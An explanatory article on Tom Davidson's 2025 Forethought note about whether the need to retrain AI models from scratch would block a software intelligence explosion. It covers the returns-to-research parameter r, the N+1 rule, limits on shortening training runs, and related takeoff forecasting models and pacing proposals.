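# Tom Davidson on whether retraining AI models from scratch would block a software intelligence explosion

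## The objection that long training runs would hold back self-improving AI

In March 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, published a short note titled *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of computing hardware stays the same. Companies take months to train a leading model, and Davidson asks whether that wait would stop the acceleration or only slow it. He mainly argues that progress would still accelerate, but that the acceleration would take about 20% longer than it would without retraining. If AI takes over AI research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs, he estimates that the whole process would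 take two to three times as long.

Davidson treats these answers as tentative. Some citations list the piece as a 2024 draft, and Forethought released it on 26 March 2025 as a "rough research note", warning that it was "less confident" in the note's methods and conclusions. The same day, Forethought published a much longer companion report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The report makes the general case that such an explosion could happen and spends about three pages on training time, the sole subject of Davidson's note.

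### The feedback loop and what works against it

AI improves when developers use more computing power or write better software. Eth and Davidson use "software" to mean nearly everything apart from the chips, including the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, the data, the prompts, and the surrounding code that lets a model use tools or work alongside other models. Human researchers do most of that work today. The report is about what follows once AI systems can do all of it, a point Forethought calls ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation").

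Research labour would become abundant at that point. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the hardware needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the figure would be many millions within a few years. They guess that this workforce would cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two. The first such systems might do less work than the same number of people. If a copy had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people, at least until the software needed less computation to run.

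Then the loop begins. Better software lets the same chips hold more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they find better software. Nobody has to build a factory or wait for a new generation of chips, which is why the process could be quick. (Eth and Davidson expect that hardware would in fact keep growing. They hold it fixed to see whether software could sustain the acceleration alone.)

The easy improvements get made first, which works against the loop. In the report's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, they take three months to write them. The doubling after that needs 18 papers, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress fizzles out because the work triples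 each time while the workforce only doubles.

If the second doubling needs only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The durations then add up to a finite total, so the model reaches infinite efficiency eight months after the start. Real software would hit some limit first. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, because the workforce then grows just fast enough to keep up with the harder problems.

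### How strong the loop might be

Eth and Davidson summarize this contest with one number, r, the returns to software research. It is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1. In the worked case, r is about 0.63 for the fizzle and about 1.7 for the explosion.

Software improvements can make a model smarter as well as reduce the compute it needs to run. Forethought therefore counts any improvement as a "doubling" of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware would.

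Small differences in r have a large effect on how fast software improves. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before the pace drops off. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The estimate of r that Eth and Davidson trust most comes from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, compared the fall in the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems between 2012 and 2022 with the growth in the number of researchers publishing in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for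 programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson roughly estimate 4 by dividing a typical annual efficiency gain of 28% by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They advise readers to be especially sceptical of this estimate.

From these figures, Eth and Davidson make a best guess that r is about 1 to 4. Part of the gap between 1.4 and 4 reflects their judgement about what the efficiency data leave out. The data exclude gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. They also miss much of the improvement in what models can do, which might raise r by up to another factor of two. In addition, Epoch measured how efficiently systems can be trained, while the loop in the worked case depends on how efficiently they can be run. Eth and Davidson reply that the two have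 improved at similar rates. In OpenAI's study of image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

A more serious problem is that all these figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power each year. They used it for experiments, and each new scale of hardware let them find easy improvements that nobody could have looked for before. Some of the progress credited to research labour may therefore have come from the additional hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes the same point about the simple model, which treats thinking as the only input. If experiments matter and do not become much cheaper, the model overstates the case for an explosion. Eth and Davidson accept much of this and lower their estimate to about 0.5 to 2 when hardware is fixed. The lower end applies if progress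 needs large experiments, and the upper end if prompting and similar methods can produce large improvements.

That range includes values on both sides of the threshold. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance that an explosion would follow if hardware stayed fixed and people did not intervene, though they give the number reluctantly because they do not want readers to fixate on it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more critical of the evidence as a whole, arguing that empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models and that experts disagree because of this.

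### From r to the speed of acceleration

An r above 1 means that progress speeds up, but how fast it speeds up depends on a second number, p, the returns to parallel labour. Doubling the amount of research labour all at once multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. If p were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice p is lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. With p at 0.3, doubling the labour at once raises the pace by only about 23%. Eth and Davidson leave this effect out of their illustrations, and they expect it to be weaker among AI systems than among people, because AI systems can share memories and copy themselves.

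Davidson's note combines r and p in a single measure, N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A low N means fast acceleration. The formula for N follows from the effects of a single software doubling.

On fixed hardware a doubling of software is, by definition, worth a doubling of research labour. On its own that would double the pace p times. But the remaining improvements are now harder to find. It follows from the definition of r that research labour would have to double 1/r times merely to keep the pace where it was, so the added difficulty takes back p/r doublings of pace. What remains is p − p/r, or p(1 − 1/r), doublings of pace for each doubling of software. The number of software doublings that yields one full doubling of pace is the reciprocal:

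N = 1 / (p(1 − 1/r))

If p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, then p × (1 − 1/r) = 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and N is about 5.6. Davidson rounds this to 5, though he thinks the true figure could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. So in his central case progress accelerates gradually, with software becoming about 32 times better before it improves at twice its initial rate.

The formula also shows how much the central case depends on a high r. Its value of 2.5 is within the estimate of 1 to 4, but above the range of 0.5 to 2 that the companion report gives for fixed hardware, the situation discussed here. With p still at 0.3, lowering r to 2 raises N to 6.7, and lowering it to 1.2 raises N to 20. As r falls towards 1, N grows without limit, and below 1 there is no acceleration for retraining to delay. Even a very large r cannot bring N below 3.3 if p is 0.3, so the very fast scenarios require AI researchers to work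 in parallel much better than a p of 0.3 implies.

### Where training time comes in

The discussion so far has left out the delay between finding a better method and having a better AI. In the worked case, the new efficiency arrives with the last paper, but real models take time to train. Developers begin with pretraining, which gives a model most of its abilities and can occupy large data centres for months. A language model spends this phase learning to predict enormous quantities of text. A shorter phase of fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour or sharpens particular skills. Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that fine-tuning was growing longer and contributing more to models' abilities, which shifts some of the delay to fine-tuning but does not remove it. Davidson put the training time of a leading model at about three months.

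They state the objection in two parts. Each generation of AI may be able to design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor may need a long training run before it can contribute anything. Together, these limits could slow progress drastically. If research took no time, each generation was twice as good as the last, and every training run lasted three months, there would be four generations a year. AI would improve 16-fold every year, however brilliant the researchers became. This growth is rapid, but it never accelerates, because faster research alone cannot shorten the training runs.

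The objection's weak point is its assumption that a training run always lasts three months. Leaving aside methods that avoid retraining, Eth and Davidson reply that the same research that makes models better also reduces the compute needed to train them, and developers can choose how to use the saving. Suppose that runs start at two months and that better algorithms then make training 30 times as efficient. Developers could put the whole gain into a more powerful model, or they could cut the run to a third of its length, about 20 days, and use the remaining factor of ten for capability. They would have good reason to shorten the run, since when progress is very fast, a model that took months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished.

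If each training run is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, the total time for any number of runs stays below a fixed limit. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, that limit is 20 months. At 75%, it is eight months. On this reasoning, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. Drawing on Davidson's modelling, the report estimates that getting from full automation to superhuman AI would take roughly one to three times as long as it would with no training.

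However, efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make the model more capable, so the loop gains less from each discovery. An explosion needs both an r above 1 and runs that keep shrinking, and Eth and Davidson concede that achieving the first might rule out the second. They also concede that every method of avoiding long runs might fail or might not sustain enough progress, and they call the bottleneck an open question.

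## Davidson's argument that retraining adds about a fifth to the time

Davidson first treats AI progress as a single step, improving software. In his central case, the pace of improvement doubles after N = 5 doublings of software. In his Forethought note, he then adds a second step, retraining.

When each new model requires research and then training, speeding up only one step speeds up the whole cycle by less. Suppose a company releases a new model every year, after nine months of research and three of training. (Davidson puts the real gap between leading models at one to two years.) If research becomes twice as fast but training does not, the cycle falls to seven and a half months, so progress is only 1.6 times as fast. Halving the time for both steps would double the overall pace.

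Davidson shortens training by using one doubling of training efficiency from software improvements to halve the length of the run, instead of using it to train a smarter model. His central case then needs six doublings of software instead of five. Five make the AI more capable, which doubles the speed of research, and one halves the training time. In general, if doubling the speed of research takes N doublings of software, also halving the training time brings the total to N + 1.

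Davidson concludes that retraining will not stop progress from accelerating, because if N is finite, so is N + 1. But he assumes that companies can spread a training run over enough chips to finish it sooner, and warns that retraining could slow progress much more if they cannot.

### The size of the delay

The figure of about 20% comes from the step from five doublings to six. It also holds for the length of the whole explosion. The short calculation that shows this restates Davidson's rule but is not his own.

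If the pace of progress doubles with every N doublings of software, the growth rate of software rises as software to the power 1/N. Let S be the level of software, starting at 1, and let g be its initial growth rate. Then

dS/dt = g × S^(1 + 1/N)

and S becomes infinite after a time N/g. The initial growth rate g is ln 2 divided by D, the time a doubling would take at the starting pace. So

time to infinity = N × D / ln 2

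which is about 1.44 × N × D. Putting N + 1 in place of N multiplies this time by 1 + 1/N. If D is one month, the results are:

| N | Months without retraining | Months with retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 1.05 |

Retraining adds the same 1.44 months in every row. That hardly matters for an explosion that would have taken more than a year, but it doubles the length of one that would have taken six weeks. The fastest scenarios therefore slow down the most proportionally, which is why Davidson thinks retraining makes them much less extreme.

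The table uses the same D with and without retraining, so it assumes software progress starts at the same pace in both cases. That is reasonable if AI takes over research gradually and companies have been shortening their training runs along the way. If AI takes over suddenly, companies have had no time to shorten their runs, and the delay is larger than the table shows.

Davidson also points out that the two steps overlap in practice, because researchers can keep improving software while the next model trains. Early on, when research is the slower step, much of the training time adds no delay, so treating the steps as sequential overstates how much retraining slows progress. The overlap helps less once research is very fast, because improvements that researchers find during a training run generally have to wait for the next one. If runs still took three months, more and more finished work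 would be waiting.

A second simplification makes the delay look too small. Researchers have to find the sixth doubling too. Finding it uses up easy improvements just as the other five do, but it adds nothing to the research workforce. With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, each doubling that goes into capability adds 0.3 doublings of pace through extra labour. Each doubling that researchers find, whatever they use it for, takes back p/r = 0.12 because the remaining improvements are harder. If the total needed is k, and one of the k goes into faster training, then

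0.3(k − 1) − 0.12k = 1

which gives k = 7.2, compared with an N of 5.6 without retraining. On this accounting the explosion takes 30% longer, and the general multiplier is 1 + p, which is always larger than 1 + 1/N. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1, so Davidson's main answer survives, but a fifth looks somewhat low.

### The rule inside a larger simulation

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden built the N + 1 rule into a more ambitious model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They used it to estimate how many years of AI progress, at recent rates, an explosion would fit into one year. Their simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Hardware stays fixed from then on.

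The simulation moves forward one software doubling at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so if full automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes 2^x times as long as the one before, where

x = p(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, x is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. After each doubling, the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r falls to zero when software reaches its limits. Progress that accelerates at first therefore slows down later, and software improvement stays finite.

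They drew four inputs at random for each run, from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

These inputs depend heavily on judgement. Five researchers surveyed about the initial speed-up gave answers that implied a factor of 10 when asked about the total effect and 28 when asked about each source separately. A simple economic model gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest gains. The estimate of the distance to the limits depends even more on judgement. They assume that training such an AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation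 as a human lifetime of learning, and then guess how far learning could improve on the human brain.

They start their estimate of r from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition and make the same kinds of adjustment as Eth and Davidson. They double it to 2.8 for gains in capability, raise it to 4 for post-training improvements, and then lower it to 1.7 for fixed hardware. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because they expect returns to have worsened by the time AI automates research.

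The first of those adjustments does not fit well with the N + 1 rule. If doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings of software, a company that uses the gain to halve its training time gives up two doublings, not one. It recovers some of that loss, because a method that trains the same model with less computation often makes the model cheaper to run as well. Davidson and Houlden estimate elsewhere in the paper that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times cheaper to run. Halving the training time therefore probably uses up between one and two doublings.

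To add retraining, they change only the exponent, replacing x with

x / (1 + |x|)

When progress is accelerating, x equals −1/N, and the new exponent correctly equals −1/(N + 1). The published derivation of the formula contains a sign error. Davidson and Houlden set x to 1/N for the accelerating case, although x is negative there, and so get x/(1 + x). With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, that expression would change x from −0.18 to −0.22, and retraining would make progress accelerate faster. The absolute value in the final formula corrects the error and gives −0.15, which raises N from 5.6 to 6.6. Each doubling then takes 90% as long as the last, compared with 88% without retraining.

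The results barely move:

| AI progress | Time allowed | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 14% |

Oddly, the extra delay makes a dramatic explosion slightly more likely. This is partly because the new exponent softens slowdowns as well as accelerations. Davidson and Houlden reason that when progress slows, companies can let training runs grow longer again and put the efficiency gains back into capability. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.6, for instance, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last without retraining and 12% longer with it.

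Progress slows for most of a typical run. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings, and from then on progress is faster with the retraining rule than without it. A run that covers ten years of progress must usually get most of the way to the limits, where r is low and the rule softens the slowdown most. That may be why the figures for ten years rise by two points.

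The starting pace is also the same in both versions. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for the time it takes to train new systems, so retraining affects only how the pace changes afterwards. The size of this allowance is hard to check. For example, the economic model behind the estimate of 15 has terms for research labour and experiments but none for training runs.

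Random sampling may also account for some of the difference. For the same model without retraining, the paper's main results give 57% for three years of progress within one year and 18% for ten, while the comparison above gives 56% and 17%. If two sets of runs of an identical model can differ by a point, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence about the effect of retraining. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

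Even without these complications, the rule would have little effect at Davidson and Houlden's median values. With p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, N is 20, and going from 20 to 21 adds 5% to the time. The multiplier 1 + p would still give 30%, since it does not depend on r. The central case of N = 5 comes from r = 2.5, which they describe as close to their median among cases where r is above 1. But in their distribution that median is about 1.9, which makes N about 7 and the added time about 14%.

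### Training time in other models of takeoff

Davidson's earlier model included no delay for training new AI systems. His 2023 Full Takeoff Model, an economic growth model, estimates how long the economy would take to go from partial to total automation (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*). According to a summary from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the model measures AI development in effective compute, which is software multiplied by physical computing power. A better algorithm therefore raises effective compute as soon as researchers find it.

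Davidson raises the question of retraining in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out the model in detail. He puts the chance that AI software could keep accelerating on fixed hardware at about 65%. His list of open problems at the end includes whether developers could avoid retraining each generation of AI during such a period. He asks how much they could gain from prompting techniques that need no new training run, and whether a larger model could start from the weights of a smaller one. He also asks how to work the answers into his analysis, so the 65% does not account for them. In the note of March 2025, he considers what happens if developers do have to retrain.

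The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a supplement on takeoff. The group describes the method in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). For each gap between two milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then simulated how much AI would speed them up. The method has no separate term for training. If the human estimates include training runs, the speed-up shortens those runs along with everything else, without using up any software progress, whereas Davidson assumes that each halving of training time uses up a doubling of software.

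In December 2025 the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which gives most weight to "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. It also allows for hardware growth. Like Davidson's 2023 model, it uses effective compute, and at first it also left out the time companies need to retrain models with new algorithms.

The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in its second update of 2026. The model now simulates the training run of the leading AI system, because a software improvement has no effect until a company trains with it. The AI Futures Project reports that this makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, the same pattern that Davidson's rule produces. The forecasters made the change while studying policies to slow AI development, and they can now also estimate the effect of policies that cut the computing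 power available for it. One forecaster suspects that the model still leaves out other steps that must happen in sequence, and so sets a minimum length of six months for a quarter of the simulated takeoffs.

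## The assumptions on which the answer depends

The delay Davidson estimates depends on how long training runs last when AI takes over research, how far companies can shorten them afterwards, and how much AI can improve without new ones. Few people have criticized his note directly, so most of the objections come from wider arguments about AI training and research. Whether AI progress would accelerate at all is a separate dispute, with weaker evidence.

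### How long runs will be when AI takes over research

In Davidson's gradual case, companies have already shortened their training runs by the time AI does all the research. He also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over before companies have shortened their runs. Retraining then makes the explosion take about three times as long if training runs initially last 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially last 30.

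Fast progress gives developers a reason to prefer short runs. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, asked when a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline should buy chips and start training. Starting early leaves more time to train, while waiting brings better chips. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time s and ends at the deadline T yields computation in proportion to

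e^(gs) × (T − s)

The best length for a training run, T − s, is 1/g, where g is the rate of progress, so faster progress means a shorter run. With hardware improving at the rate estimated in 2022, the best length is 3.6 years. Software progress is another reason to delay the start, and including it cuts the figure to 1.2 years. Including growing budgets as well cuts it to six and a half months, or to about ten months if developers can add new chips during the run.

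On fixed hardware only software improves, and the best length for a training run is the doubling time of software divided by ln 2. If software doubles every six months, the best length is almost nine months. At one doubling a month, the pace in Davidson's simulation, it is about 44 days, which lies between his two starting lengths. The best length halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, as the N + 1 rule requires. But by this formula a three-month run becomes too long only once software doubles about every two months, so companies may feel little pressure to shorten their runs until progress has sped up about threefold.

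Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI reported in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025) that training runs for leading language models had grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Using newer growth rates, they estimated that runs longer than about nine months would not be worthwhile, and expected companies to reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If the trend holds and full automation arrives suddenly around then, runs will start out longer than 100 days, and retraining will cause a longer delay than in Davidson's simulation.

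The formula is a better guide to how long a training run could last than to how long companies will train. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the formula with past runs. Their lengths were consistent with every upper bound except the shortest, but the data did not support the theory of how researchers choose a length. Developers also have to weigh the benefit of more training against the customers and attention they lose by releasing late.

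There is little public evidence on the length of training runs in 2026, but more on how often companies produce new base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining rather than updates of old ones. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these measurements for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Thirteen models over that period is roughly three a year, whereas Davidson put one to two years between leading models. The comparison is loose, since some of the 13 may be smaller models, but it suggests that long gaps between base models are no longer a safe assumption.

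### Whether runs can keep shrinking

Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies cannot spread training over enough chips. Even on the same chips, a run that needs half the computation may not finish in half the time, because part of the work has to happen in order. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, pool their results and adjust the model before the next step can begin. Adding chips speeds up the work within a step, but the chips then have to exchange more data, which takes time.

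Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates two limits on a three-month training run. Above about 2 × 10^28 operations, moving data takes so long that the chips stand idle much of the time. At about 2 × 10^31 operations, network delays make the run impossible with any number of chips. Davidson's simulation starts from a run of 10^29 operations in 100 days, about five times the first limit.

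The second limit follows from the time available for each step. Suppose a model has M parameters and trains on 20 tokens (pieces of text) for each parameter, in batches of B tokens. A run of length T then has 20M/B steps. In each step, data must pass through every layer of the model and back, with a network delay d at each of about four exchanges per layer. The run is possible only if

4 × layers × d ≤ T × B / (20M)

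With Epoch AI's values of 120 layers, a delay of nine microseconds and batches of four million tokens, a training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. On the same assumptions, Davidson's 100-day run would have about 140 million steps, with 60 milliseconds available for each. If a company shortens the run by using less computation on the same chips, the model and its training data both shrink, and the time per step falls only as the square root of the run's length. The run could therefore shrink about 190-fold, to half a day, before steps reached the 4.3-millisecond minimum. Under the N + 1 rule, progress would by then be about 190 times as fast as at the start.

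So network delay is unlikely to stop training runs from shrinking early in an explosion. Wasted chip capacity would become a problem sooner, because the same number of chips would have to share an ever smaller model. Larger batches would help, up to the point where extra text in each training step adds little. If batches can grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, Epoch AI's limit for efficient training rises to about 3 × 10^30 operations, well above the training run Davidson starts from. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds, is also delayed because the model has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. An AI that learns from tasks lasting days therefore cannot complete that training in an afternoon.

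Even if training runs stopped getting shorter, progress could still accelerate, because each new model can use everything researchers found while the last one trained. A simple calculation illustrates this, using Davidson's p of 0.3 and r of 2.5, an initial pace of one software doubling a month, and runs that always last three months. Software improves about 6-fold in the first quarter, then 5-fold, 8-fold, 13-fold and 29-fold in the next four. Without retraining, software in the same equations reaches infinity after about eight months. Fixed-length runs therefore cause a severe delay, but growth stays at a constant rate only if there is also a limit on how much better each generation can be than the last. Such a limit is plausible, because a company that had tested its new methods only in small experiments might not trust a 29-fold jump in a single run.

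### How far AI can improve without a new base model

Davidson's model leaves out better prompting, better tools and more efficient ways to run AI models. He thinks such gains might allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch. Reinforcement learning on an existing base model has already produced large gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

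Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, find it plausible in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. That AI could then probably build smarter ones, even if companies had agreed not to train better base models.

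OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives pretraining a larger role. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI's measurements show that pretraining is still yielding gains. According to Cotra and colleagues, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026) draws the same conclusion from these figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

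These findings are compatible. Better base models clearly bring large gains, but that does not prove AI research would stall without them, and o3 shows how much a company can gain from a base model no better than the last. Nobody has shown how long such gains continue before a better base model becomes necessary, and Larsen and colleagues call the question unclear. It would be enough for Davidson's estimate if post-training kept AI researchers improving during each training run, since waiting for the next base model would then slow progress less.

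Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after deployment, would shorten the delay further. The closest thing to it in wide use is in-context learning, where a model picks up a skill from material in its prompt without changing its weights. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson describes in-context learning as already much more flexible than training from scratch and much better at learning from little data, though it still has large weaknesses. He expects improvement to depend on models that can accumulate internal "thoughts" instead of a list of words. An AI researcher with that ability could start using a new method soon after its discovery.

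The largest discoveries may be the hardest to use this way. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents the view that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn efficiently from limited data, and cites Davidson among the optimists who expect them quickly. But a company that adopts a fundamentally different architecture generally has to train a new model from scratch, and that model has to learn how to do research with the new methods. Today's models learned about current techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples, but none exist for a technique that AI has just invented. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". Developers can make up for this loss by having AI write a large and varied body of training material, which makes retraining more expensive than he assumed in his note of March 2025.

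### Whether software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware

Davidson assumes in his note that r is above 1, but the companion report's range for r with fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2, so r could be 1 or lower.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI describe problems with the data behind such ranges. Researchers often measure the effort behind a field's progress by counting its published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff and computing power of AI companies leaves out academic effort, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. The measure of progress is also weak, because it is an average rate that researchers assume to be constant.

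Their larger objection concerns experiments. They calculate r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Computing power gets a weight of about two thirds and staff the remaining third. With yearly growth rates of 1.1 for software, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, this gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

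If hardware is fixed, only the third of research input that comes from labour can grow. If each input can partly make up for a shortage of the other, r falls to about 0.3. The same adjustment lowers all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates to below 1, including those that started well above 1.

Davidson had addressed this problem in April 2025, in a Forethought essay about whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion. He argued that capable AI researchers could choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones, and that more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. The last point matters most for Ho and Whitfill's calculation. If the computing power needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of labour, and the threefold cut disappears. Most of the cut remains if researchers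 can only test new methods at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly assigned computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers.

In his paper of September 2026, Davidson considers a shortage of data. AI companies now improve their training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which is harder. He argues that this would slow every step of an explosion by about the same proportion. If each step was going to be shorter than the last, the steps will still get shorter when each takes 50% longer. In the N formula, the initial doubling time D rises by 50% and N stays the same, so the whole explosion takes 50% longer. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled its length.

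This argument does not carry over directly to retraining, because a training run of fixed length adds the same number of days to every cycle and so takes up a larger share of the cycle as research gets faster. The delay stays proportional to research time only if training runs shorten along with it.

Forethought's paper also describes a more damaging possibility, which arises because some algorithms bring larger gains when companies train with more computation and data. If progress would be half as fast with training computation held constant, Davidson writes, r would be half as large, and this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Any estimate of r below 2 would fall below 1. The central estimate of 2.5 would fall to 1.25, and N would rise from 5.6 to about 17. Shorter runs could make this worse because, on fixed hardware, halving a run's length also halves its computation, which may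 reduce the gains from these algorithms. The N + 1 rule does not include this loss.

Results like these can look more precise than the evidence allows. Ho and Whitfill note that economists built the underlying model for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, research labour would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the range in which researchers have tested the model. Davidson and Houlden's advice to trust at most one significant figure partly addresses this criticism. Rounding helps with an estimated delay of 20% or 30%, but it cannot determine whether r is above or below 1.

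### Why a six-week delay might cost only a few days

A real delay to a training run prompted a similar estimate. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next leading Claude model in November 2026, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait until January to improve security and alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a six-week delay of this kind postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

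The estimate is so low because the model assumes that other research and development continues during the delay, and that the postponed training run can use the better methods researchers find in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues describe the same effect in their analysis of a cap on pretraining, where unused discoveries pile up and a company that later drops the cap can quickly return close to its earlier path.

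Davidson considers a case in which every new generation of AI has to wait for a training run and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Anthropic's delay, by contrast, happens once, before AI has fully automated research, and the AI Futures Project's model includes hardware growth. A closer comparison is Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that applying such a rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Both delays are far longer than the effect of Anthropic's single six-week delay.

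In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because AI research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. These waits stay the same length however fast research becomes, like training runs that companies cannot shorten.
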